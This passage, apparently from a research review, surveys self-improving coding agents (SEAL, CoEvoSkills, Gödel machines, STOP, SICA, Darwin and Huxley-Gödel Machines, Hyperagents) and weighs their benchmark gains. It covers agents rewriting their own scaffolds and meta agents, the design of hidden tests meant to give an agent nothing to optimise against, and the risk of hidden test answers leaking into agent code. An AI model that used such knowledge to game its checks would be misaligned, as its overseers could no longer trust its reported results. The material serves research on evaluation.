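Guo and colleagues' version is called SEAL. The agent still writes tests and uses them to find bugs, but a hidden test compares each new program with the current one. If the current program scores b and the new one scores c, SEAL accepts the new one when

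c ≥ b − δ

where δ is a small allowance for chance. If b is 14 and the allowance is 10%, the new program needs at least 12.6. If it scores less, the scaffold restores both the old program and the old tests. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted its change, because a score would give it something new to optimise against.

With SEAL, all six models did better in Breakout. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 7.9 to 30.0, about the same as the human reference score. When the agent could also see the hidden test's scores, five of the six models did worse and the other did the same. Each figure is an average of three runs, and in some cases the runs varied very widely, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

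Much of the benefit may come from keeping the old version rather than from the hidden test. In a smaller comparison, Guo and colleagues gave four models the same number of attempts under each condition. The average Breakout score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 when the agent's own tests could reject a change and restore the old program, and 15.4 with SEAL. The agent's own tests thus achieved about four fifths of SEAL's improvement. This qualifies the paper's title, since self-written tests can be quite useful when the agent has to compare each change with its existing program.

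A hidden test can also be wrong. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEAL accepted a revised program that scored higher than its predecessor on the hidden test (14.2, up from 12.7) but lower in the final evaluation (13.8, down from 17.6). SEAL then rejected all 19 later attempts, which prevented further decline but also kept the weaker program in place.

An agent can also have a different model check its work. Song and colleagues found that a stronger checker increased the gap, while a stronger writer reduced it because its mistakes were harder to spot. A weaker model did not always help when it checked a stronger one. An outside checker therefore works best when it is more capable than the agent, which is impossible if the agent is already the strongest model available.

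### Verifiers that improve with the agent

Yang and colleagues conclude that evaluation must become automatic and keep pace with the system, because fixed tests go out of date and people can't review every change. The verifier must then improve without becoming more lenient. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, describe one design, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops agents and evaluators together in separate periods to keep the standard of success from shifting too erratically.

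Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoSkills*, tried a related approach on SkillsBench tasks. One session of a model writes a skill and runs it. A second session writes tests based on the task, its input files and the results, without seeing the skill or the reasoning behind it. The separation is meant to keep the second session from copying the first one's mistakes. If a test fails, the second session explains what went wrong and the first revises the skill.

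Once the skill passes all these tests, the scaffold runs it again and applies the benchmark's own hidden tests, which return only pass or fail. After a failure, the second session has to write better tests, and the process continues. The scaffold can use the hidden tests up to five times per task.

With Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting skills raised the pass rate from 30.6% to 71.1%, while skills written by experts raised it to 53.5%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the second session and left only the hidden pass-or-fail result, the rate was 41.1%, about the same as when the agent only read the background documents (42.4%). Those two figures are from single runs, but both are far below 71.1%. Self-written tests evidently help a lot when the agent can learn from them what to fix.

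One task shows that such tests can accept bad answers and reject good ones. The agent had to find how long a planet takes to orbit its star, to five decimal places, from measurements of the star's brightness. Its first successful program passed all 15 self-written tests but only three of the four hidden ones, because the self-written tests allowed an error of 1%. Later, stricter tests rejected a period of 3.24156 days because the calculation in the tests gave 3.24158, which was less accurate. The final program passed all 22 self-written tests and all four hidden ones.

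The averages suggest that false passes were common. The loop ran the hidden tests only after a skill had passed every self-written test, and it did so an average of 2.4 times per task, or about 204 times across 85 tasks. Only 75 tasks ended with a full pass, which implies that the skill failed the hidden tests in more than 60% of these runs. Difficult tasks account for a disproportionate share of the failures because they get more attempts, but the library would still have stored many faulty skills if the self-written tests had been the only check.

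Even a pass on the hidden tests was not fully reliable. The agent passed them on 75 of the 85 tasks (88%), but the average pass rate in later runs was 71.1%. Some skills probably passed by luck in one of up to five attempts, or worked only some of the time.

The comparison with expert skills is also uneven. CoEvoSkills refined each skill using pass-or-fail results from the same task it was later scored on, whereas reviewers had rejected expert skills that gave away the solution. Other models gained 35 to 44 points from the skills Opus had developed, but they were solving the same tasks, so the result doesn't show how well the skills would work on new ones.

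Zhang and colleagues did not report a version that relied only on self-written tests. An agent working on an unfamiliar office task would often have only its own tests, with no hidden tests to show that they were too easy.

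## Can an agent rewrite its own program?

An agent can rewrite its own scaffold, because the scaffold is ordinary code, and several agents have raised their scores on programming tasks this way. They judge each edit by running the new version on a set of tasks and checking the score, without first proving that the edit will help, so weaknesses in the tests can mislead them. The gains have been large for agents that started with crude tools and much smaller for those that started with good ones.

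### Proving that a change will help

The strictest design for a self-rewriting program is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber set out in *Gödel Machines*. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves. The machine's first program contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and a utility function, which measures how well the machine is doing. It also contains a proof searcher, which works systematically through possible proofs. Once the searcher proves that a particular rewrite would be useful, the machine carries it out. Schmidhuber's later overview, *2006* (2007), adds that the axioms include whatever is known about the environment, and that a rewrite may destroy the proof searcher.

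The machine has to prove that switching to the new program now is better than keeping the old one and searching for a better rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one. But the guarantee depends on how accurate the axioms are, and the machine won't make a useful change unless it can prove that the change is useful.

Requiring a proof that each edit helps rules out practically every edit to a language-model agent. For example, an edit might make the scaffold show the model ten random rows of a file before the model writes any code. Proving that this helps would require axioms that predict how a network with billions of weights responds to the extra rows, for every file it will ever receive. Nobody has such axioms. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider formal proofs impossible in practice without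 restrictive assumptions about the system. They give the example of a tool for running tests, which may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

### Testing the change instead

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used trials instead of proofs. They started with a short program called an improver. It takes a scoring function, a program and a language model L, and uses the model to look for a version of the program that scores higher. The improver is itself a program, so it can work on its own code:

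Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

I₀ is the improver that people wrote, and Iₜ is the version after t rounds. The function û scores an improver by how well it improves solutions to other problems. Zelikman and colleagues reasoned that an improver good at this will probably also be good at improving itself.

Only the improver's code could change; the model and the scoring function were fixed. The problems were small algorithmic puzzles, such as 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. The method produced non-trivial improvements, and did so more often when the model could read the scoring function's source code than when it had only an English description. So a model can improve the code that calls it, at least on puzzles with exact scores.

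Later systems work on real software and are usually tested on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a bug report or a request for a change. In a post about its own results, Anthropic explains that the agent receives the project's code from before the problem was solved. The agent passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests that came with the original solution.

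Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, gave their agent, SICA, access to its entire Python codebase. It could edit its prompts, its tools, the sub-agents to which it hands parts of a job, and an overseer that checks every 30 seconds whether an agent is stuck. In each round, the best version so far looks through the record of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and programs it. SICA defines "best" by a formula that also counts cost and time:

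U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 s)

An agent that solves a problem in 150 seconds for $2 scores 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.825. One that takes 290 seconds and $9 to find the right answer scores 0.53, barely more than the 0.50 for giving up at once. Running out of time halves the score. The formula therefore strongly rewards speed.

Over 15 rounds, SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%, and ended at 51%. The run cost about $7,000. The score rose unevenly, with 47% in round 9 and 27% in round 13, but chance alone moves a score on 50 tasks by about seven points. SICA started with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, and soon wrote tools that change parts of a file. Later it added one that finds where a piece of code is defined.

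Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that their five-minute limit held down the first version's score and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing. SICA hardly improved on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It averaged 76% on these at the start, although o3-mini, one of the models inside it, scored 87% and 79% by itself. The researchers suspect that crude scaffold features meant to encourage reasoning may interrupt a model that already reasons well. They also found that early ideas shaped later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to produce variations on it.

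### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) also tests its edits, but doesn't always build on the best version. It keeps an archive of agent versions and may return to any of them. In outline:

```
archive = [starting agent]
repeat 80 times:
    parent = pick(archive)
    proposal = diagnose(parent, a failed task)     # o1
    child = parent.edit(parent's code, proposal)   # Claude
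    score = test(child)
    if child can still edit code:
        archive.add(child, score)
```

The starting agent is deliberately simple. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and has one tool that runs commands and another that views, creates or overwrites whole files.

To pick a parent, the DGM gives every agent a weight that depends on its score α, from 0 to 1, and on n, the number of its children that can still edit code:

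s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

w = s / (1 + n)

The probability of choosing an agent is its w divided by the sum of all the weights. Agents with a perfect score are excluded because they have nothing left to fix. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The first solves 50% of its tasks and has four children, so its s is 0.5 and its w is 0.1. The second solves 40% and has no children, so its w is 0.27. The third solves 20% and has one child, so its w is 0.02. Their chances of being chosen are about 25%, 68% and 6%. The second agent is the most likely choice, although it isn't the best, because the DGM has not yet built on it.

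A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses why the parent failed a task. It reads the parent's code, the log of the task, the attempted solution, and the hidden tests and their results. It must propose one improvement to the agent that would help with any project, written like a request to a software engineer. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available, but they see no fundamental reason why the agent couldn't do this step itself.

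Showing o1 the hidden tests risks leaking the answers into the agent's code. The researchers read the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

The parent then treats the proposal as an ordinary programming task on its own code. Zhang and colleagues chose programming benchmarks because they assume that an agent that gets better at changing other people's code also gets better at changing its own.

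Testing happens in stages because a run of 60 tasks costs about $350. A child first attempts ten tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140. Every child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. On SWE-bench, about 41 of the 80 new agents (51%) met this condition.

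The DGM could not change its models' weights, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues envision agents that rewrite the program used to train their underlying model, but they did not try to build one.

### What the DGM found

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%, with the same underlying model. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in languages such as C++, Rust and Java. In that run, o3-mini attempted the exercises and Claude edited the agent. The score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

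The best SWE-bench agent gained the ability to view a range of lines instead of a whole file. Its overwrite command was replaced with one that swaps a given piece of text for another, and makes no change if the text appears more than once. When a conversation grows too long for the context window, the scaffold now summarises the older part. It also rejects a solution that is empty or changes only test files and lets the model start again, for up to three attempts in total. A later change makes the agent produce several solutions and has a model choose the best.

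None of these changes depends much on a particular model. Most of the benefit carried over when Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with other models on the same 200 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of them with the starting scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one, while o3-mini solved 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself.

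The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%. On Polyglot itself, it raised the scores of other models only slightly, from 32.0% to 33.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gains this small are weak evidence of transfer, though Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence too. The agent's scaffold may mainly have corrected problems that o3-mini had and Claude didn't.

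### What the archive added

Zhang and colleagues compared the DGM with three reduced versions. The first has no archive and always edits its latest working version. The second keeps the archive but always edits the highest-scoring agent, much as SICA does. In the third, the starting agent makes all the edits, so improved agents solve tasks but never work on the next version.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
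|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes all edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Without an archive, the DGM barely improved, because each bad edit becomes the basis for everything that follows, and the agent has to repair it with tools that the edit may have damaged. Always choosing the best agent avoids this problem but can miss edits that lead to better agents later. In the full run, two of the final agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A search that followed only the best score would probably have abandoned that lineage.

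The comparison rests on few repeated runs and unequal budgets. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full DGM only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Always editing the best agent scored 30.0%, well below that range, so the archive probably helps on Polyglot. They report no repeats for SWE-bench, where one lucky or unlucky early edit could account for much of a ten-point difference. The full DGM also cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 each for the version without an archive and the one with a fixed editor, because it produced more working agents and had to test them all. The results don't show how the reduced versions would have scored with the same budget.

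### How impressive is 50%?

The rise from 20% to 50% on 200 tasks is too large to be luck, since chance moves a score by about 3.5 points. But luck may have added a few points, because the winner was the best of about 40 agents with noisy scores, and Zhang and colleagues reported its score on tasks that had helped to select it. Their Polyglot results show how large this effect can be. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% on the full set. The starting agent, which nobody had selected for its score, got 14.0% and 14.2%.

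The 200 SWE-bench tasks also cover a narrow range of software, since they come from three projects and about three quarters concern one of them, the web framework Django. A general improvement in file editing should help on other projects too, but the score doesn't measure this.

The low starting point matters much more. Anthropic had already built a scaffold for the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a short prompt and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. This scaffold scored 49% on all 500 tasks. Its editing tool replaces a given piece of text and makes no change if there is more than one match, just like the one the DGM arrived at. Both tools also name their inputs `old_str` and `new_str`. This design may have been in Claude's training data.

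The DGM thus took two weeks to improve its scaffold from much worse than the standard one to about as good. OpenHands, a more elaborate scaffold that people had built around the same model, scored 51.0% on the DGM's 200 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the starting scaffold, which also suggests that the tools rather than the model limited the score.

It is still remarkable that an automatic process found these features from its own failures, without anyone choosing among the edits. But the agent was catching up with human designers, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether it could get far ahead of them.

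The benchmark has since lost much of its standing. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after finding that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the example of a correct fix that renames a function and fails because the original tests expect the old name.

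These faults have little effect on the DGM's before-and-after comparison, because both scores come from the same model and the same tasks. They matter more for recent agents that score above 70%, because a good share of the tasks they still fail may be faulty, and some of the tasks they pass may have been in their training data.

### Later systems

Work in this area has multiplied. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) cites seven more systems that optimise scaffolds, all from July to October 2026. Three successors to the DGM show the effects of a better starting scaffold, newer models or a stricter rule for accepting edits.

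Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, did away with the long search. Their agent starts from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that can only run commands, and writes its own tools while it works on a task. After every step, the model gets a message prompting it to consider whether a new tool would help. In one task, the agent wrote a program to display library records stored in a format that people can't easily read. It also wrote an editing tool that warns when it can't find the text to replace, because the usual command reports success in that case even though it has changed nothing.

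On the full 500-task SWE-bench Verified benchmark, the gains were modest but consistent across four models. GPT-5 went from 65.0% to 68.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 70.6% to 75.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 74.2% to 77.4%. A smaller version of GPT-5 gained 3.2 points. These gains of three to five points are probably a better guide than the DGM's 30-point gain to what an agent can add to a scaffold that already works well.

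Xia and colleagues also compared Live-SWE-agent with published results on a set of 60 tasks. It solved 65.0%, against 50.0% for SICA, 53.3% for the DGM and 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later relative of the DGM. That is only five more tasks than the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved, but Live-SWE-agent needed no search beforehand, while the DGM's search took 1,231 hours. Live-SWE-agent apparently starts each task without the tools from earlier ones. If so, it would not count as self-improving under Ren and colleagues' definition.

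*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) evolves several agents together. In the DGM, a useful tool stays in the branch where it first appeared. Here, two parents are chosen each round, and each can read the other's edits and failure logs before they write the next versions. The best agent ended up with eight of the nine most useful tools found during the run, compared with five for the best agent in the researchers' own run of the DGM. It scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%, while their DGM run reached 56.7%.

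The rise of 51 points isn't comparable with the DGM's 30, because the underlying model changed partway through. The first 20 rounds used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the last ten used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is stronger. Evolution added 9,663 lines of code, and the resulting agent scored 71.0%. Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same, 70.6%, in Xia and colleagues' tests with the plain mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines.

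Weng and colleagues ran DGM with the same schedule of models and number of agents, so the 14-point lead over it could still be a real benefit of sharing. But the two results may come from different sets of tasks, because 56.7% can't be a score out of 500 tasks, and 34 out of 60 rounds to it.

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the DGM's) provides the cleanest test of a fixed model. The same model solves the tasks and proposes the edits, without advice from a stronger model. An evaluation program first groups the failures by cause. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause, and the scaffold tests each edit on two sets of tasks. The model sees the failures from one set but nothing from the other. The scaffold keeps an edit only if neither score falls and at least one rises, much like the hidden test in SEAL. It then merges the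 edits it kept.

The researchers tried this with three open models on three benchmarks: Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs), 100 tasks from SWE-benchVerified, and AppWorld (operating several simulated apps). The table gives the overall pass rates before and after.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
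| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

All nine scores rose, including on the hidden tasks. Many of the edits are simple advice tailored to the model's habits. MiniMax M2.5 often ran out of time before writing the required file, so its new scaffold includes instructions to create a first version early and to change course after 50 tool calls. Qwen kept repeating commands that had failed, and its scaffold now includes a rule against this.

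The hidden tasks are not a fully independent test, because they help decide which edits survive. The rule for accepting edits prevents the final score on them from being lower than the first, except through chance or the effects of merging edits. The smallest gain was one more success in 66 attempts, which raised GLM-5 from 48.5% to 50.0% on the hidden SWE-bench tasks. Most of the other gains are too large to dismiss as that small. But here too the starting scaffold was minimal, and the researchers did not compare the results with a good scaffold written by people.

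## Does an agent that rewrites itself get better at rewriting itself?

An agent can get better at producing improvements, not only at solving tasks. In one experiment, the editing procedures that had developed on two kinds of task helped agents improve much faster on a third. But the advantage was no longer clear after 200 rounds, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that improvement speeds itself up.

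### Better at tasks or better at improving

Suppose an agent correctly cleans 100 of 200 test spreadsheets, and each round of edits to its own code adds five more. After ten rounds it cleans 150. The scores would look the same if a person whose skill never changed had made all the edits, so they don't show that the agent has become a better editor. An agent that has become a better editor may also gain less per round than it did at the start, if the remaining spreadsheets are harder.

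A task-level improvement helps an agent solve its tasks, while a meta-level improvement helps it produce later improvements. Only meta-level improvement makes the process recursive. For an agent that cleans spreadsheets, showing the model ten random rows of each file is a task-level change. Making the agent read the failures of its last ten versions before it proposes an edit is a meta-level change, because it may improve the next edit even though it doesn't by itself help the agent clean more spreadsheets.

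Ren and colleagues use a similar distinction to sort the early history of the field. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program played better with experience, but its learning procedure was fixed, so they count it as a learning system but not a fully self-improving one. In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and others developed the success-story algorithm, which let a program modify its own way of learning. At each checkpoint, the algorithm undid modifications that had not led to a higher long-term rate of reward.

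### When coding skill is enough

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) treats self-improvement as "fundamentally a coding task", so the DGM's design assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting itself. The best evidence for this is that the DGM did worse when the starting agent made every edit, though that comparison used few runs with unequal budgets.

The assumption that better coding makes an agent better at rewriting itself is reasonable for tools. An agent that can replace one line without overwriting the whole file will do better at other people's code and at its own. The assumption is less convincing for deciding what to change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model makes that decision, following a prompt that people wrote and the agent can't edit, so the agent can only get better at carrying out the improvements that model chooses.

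Outside programming, the tools an agent builds for its tasks no longer help it rewrite itself. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes poetry. Writing better poems doesn't make it any better at editing its own code, so a search that selects parent agents by their poems could easily produce agents that write good poems but program badly.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

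*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) found that a coding agent's own score was only weakly related to how well its descendants did. A high-scoring agent may produce poor descendants, while a mediocre one may lead to something much better.

Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), borrows the idea of a clade from the biologist Julian Huxley. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants, as mammals are. The clade-metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

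CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], for all a′ in the clade of a

U(a′) is the share of tasks that agent a′ solves, and E means the average over all the ways the rest of the search could go. Nobody can know this number during the search, so the HGM estimates it by pooling every test result in the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

For example, suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 4 of 10 each. Agent B passes 8 of 20, but its children pass 7 and 8 of 10. A has the better individual score, 60% against 40%. But A's clade has passed 20 of 40 tests (50%), while B's has passed 23 of 40 (57.5%). HGM would therefore favour B as the next parent.

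For each clade, the HGM randomly draws a plausible success rate based on the passes and failures so far, then picks the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it still has a chance of being picked. The HGM also tests agents on one task at a time instead of giving every new agent a batch, so it can soon stop testing an agent that keeps failing. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. That allows about eight agents after 32 tests and about 55 after 800.

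Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to the exact CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that searching for proofs uses no resources, and that every edit uses the same amount. The theorem is a good reason to care about CMP, but it guarantees nothing about the HGM, which only estimates CMP.

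To test the estimate, the researchers compared the measure each system uses to choose parents with the best score later found among the chosen agent's descendants. For the HGM, they left out the branch containing that best descendant, so the estimate didn't already include the result it was predicting. The table shows the correlations, weighted toward agents with more test results, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

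| System | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The HGM's advantage depends partly on how the agents are weighted. When all agents count equally, its correlation on SWE-bench falls to 0.51, not far above SICA's 0.44 and the DGM's 0.41, but its correlation on Polyglot rises to 0.87.

CMP is also an indirect measure of editing skill. Descendants inherit an agent's tools as well as its way of making edits, so a clade may do well because its ancestor had a good file editor and no descendant broke it. A large clade also tends to have a higher best score than a small one because it includes more attempts. CMP is useful for deciding where to search next, but a high value doesn't prove that an agent is good at improving agents.

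All three systems then started from the same agent, and each had a budget of 800 tests. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the HGM raised the score from 40.0% to 56.7% and finished slightly ahead of the DGM. SICA came last and ran into repeated errors before it had used half its budget. On Polyglot, the score rose from 20.3% to 30.5% with the HGM, 27.1% with the DGM and 25.4% with SICA. The HGM's lead over the DGM is about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck.

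The saving in computing time is more convincing. The HGM used 517 CPU-hours on SWE-bench, less than half as many as the DGM, and 347 on Polyglot, where the DGM used 2,385. Some of the saving came from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from choosing better parents.

In a larger run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the HGM raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had never used. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a human-designed scaffold running the same model. The improvement carried over to new tasks, and the final agent performed about as well as a good human design. But these scores only measure how well the agents solve tasks, so they don't show whether later agents were any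 better at rewriting themselves than the first one.

### Putting the editor inside the program

Hyperagents are a more direct attempt to make an agent better at improving itself. Jenny Zhang led both this work and the DGM. A task agent solves the tasks, and a meta agent modifies agents. A fixed meta agent would limit how far the task agent could improve. A third agent could improve the meta agent, but the third agent would then be fixed, and adding more agents would only repeat the problem. A hyperagent avoids this by putting the task agent and the meta agent in one program, all of which the meta agent can edit, including its own code.

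Zhang and colleagues combined hyperagents with the DGM's archive. The starting meta agent has tools for running commands and editing files, and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. It also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds remaining. The set-up doesn't refer to programming benchmarks, so it can be used for any task with a score.

The main experiment combined two tasks. In paper review, the task agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it, and is scored on the share of correct predictions. In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function that a training algorithm uses to teach a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, and in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

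The researchers ran each version five times for 100 rounds. The table gives the median scores on test tasks that the search had not used.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, starting meta agent makes all edits | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
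| DGM customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review makes the improvement in judging papers look much larger than it was, because the starting agent scored zero for giving its answers in the wrong format. Guessing would have scored about 0.5, and one version that accepted 99% of papers scored 0.49. A human-written reviewing program scored 0.630. The hyperagents' median is higher, but its 95% confidence interval of 0.590 to 0.750 includes that score.

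The robot result needs a similar comparison. A simple reward for height, which teaches the robot to stand as tall as it can, scores 0.348. The hyperagents' rewards scored 0.372 and nearly always taught the robot to jump, which is a better solution. The gain is more interesting than its size suggests, because a robot rewarded only for its current height has little reason to crouch before a jump.

The third row of the table shows most directly whether the meta agent got better at making edits. When the starting meta agent made all the edits, the system did much worse on both tasks, by a statistically significant margin. Letting the meta agent change evidently made it a better editor, at least compared with a very crude starting point.

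The hyperagents' lead over the customised DGM was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two are equally good, because with five runs each, a test can detect a difference only if nearly all the runs differ in the same direction. The hyperagents' clearest advantage is in saving human work, since people had rewritten the customised DGM's prompt for diagnosing failures to suit the new tasks, and the hyperagents worked without that help.

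They also improved at programming. In five runs on Polyglot with the DGM's models and 80 rounds, the median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The DGM had finished with a higher score on the full benchmark but gained slightly less.

The logs show that some meta agents added a program that records every version's scores and calculates whether recent versions are better than earlier ones, and some added a memory file for conclusions and plans. In one run, version 55 predicted 63% of decisions correctly but accepted only 38% of the papers it should have. Version 64 was more balanced, with 61% correct. Version 66 accepted 94% of all papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent noted in its memory that an earlier edit had over-corrected, and wrote a new prompt with explicit grounds for rejection.

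A person adjusting a prompt would keep much the same notes. They are useful for almost any task with a score, so a meta agent could plausibly carry the habit of note-keeping to a different kind of work.

### Measuring the ability to improve

To test this, Zhang and colleagues needed a measure that separates a good editor from a good starting point. Their measure, improvement@k, takes a meta agent M and a task agent A. M makes up to k new task agents, starting from A and building on the results, while M itself stays fixed. Then

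improvement@k = test score of the best new agent − test score of A

The researchers pick the best agent by its score on a validation set that is separate from the test used to evaluate it.

Suppose the starting agent A scores 0.20 on the test, and the meta agent M makes three new agents from it. They score 0.25, 0.45 and 0.40 on the validation set and 0.22, 0.38 and 0.41 on the test. The researchers would choose the agent with the highest validation score, 0.45, so M's improvement@3 is 0.38 − 0.20 = 0.18. If another meta agent also starts from A and its chosen agent scores 0.25 on the test, its improvement@3 is only 0.05, so it is a worse editor than M. M is kept fixed because otherwise the measure would also reflect how well its later versions edit.

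The new task was grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. The task agent received the problem, a proposed solution, a reference solution and grading guidelines, and awarded the proposed solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score was the share of its grades that matched an expert's.

The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots. They chose it by how much its descendants had improved on it, giving less weight to improvements that came many generations later. This resembles the HGM's idea of judging an agent by its clade. Each meta agent then had 50 rounds to improve a mathematics grader.

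The starting meta agent had a median improvement@50 of 0.0. Meta agents from the customised DGM's runs also had a median of 0.0, which suggests that the DGM's success on papers and robots came from the prompts people had adapted for it. The transferred hyperagents reached 0.630. The researchers also transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately to find out which was responsible for the improvement.

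| Transferred part | Improvement@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is the best evidence in either paper that a program can get better at editing programs. The meta agents had never seen the grading task, the underlying model was the same throughout, and the results were consistent across all five runs. Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent.

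It is less clear what the meta agents had become good at. The starting grader scored zero because its output was in the wrong format, the same fault that had given the starting paper reviewer a zero. Meta agents from the earlier runs came from lineages that had already fixed this fault. Correcting the format lets the model use the grading ability it already had, so a large part of the 0.63 may come from that one repair. A fairer test would have started with a grader whose output was already in the correct format.

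One run started from ProofAutoGrader, a working grader designed by people. After 200 rounds with a transferred meta agent, its test score rose from 0.670 to 0.700. On the full benchmark, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly because the new version was better at recognising partly correct and almost correct solutions, though it was somewhat worse at recognising fully correct ones. A gain of three or four points over a good human design is worth having, but it is far smaller than 0.63.

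Improvement@k also counts new agents rather than computing power. A developed meta agent can call the model more times in each round, within a time limit, so some of its advantage may come from this extra work. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing methods with equal budgets as a next step.

### Do the gains build on each other?

If meta-level improvements compound, a system that starts with a better meta agent should pull further ahead as it improves itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running hyperagents on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, this time letting the meta agents edit themselves. Runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (confidence interval 0.550 to 0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680) for runs that began with the crude starting agent. The difference wasn't significant.

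The transferred agents had a large head start, but the others nearly caught up. The transferred agents also gained little from the extra time, which would be unlikely if improvements compounded strongly. With their meta agents fixed, they had reached a median of 0.630 after 50 rounds. Running four times as many rounds and letting them edit the meta agent raised the median by only 0.01.

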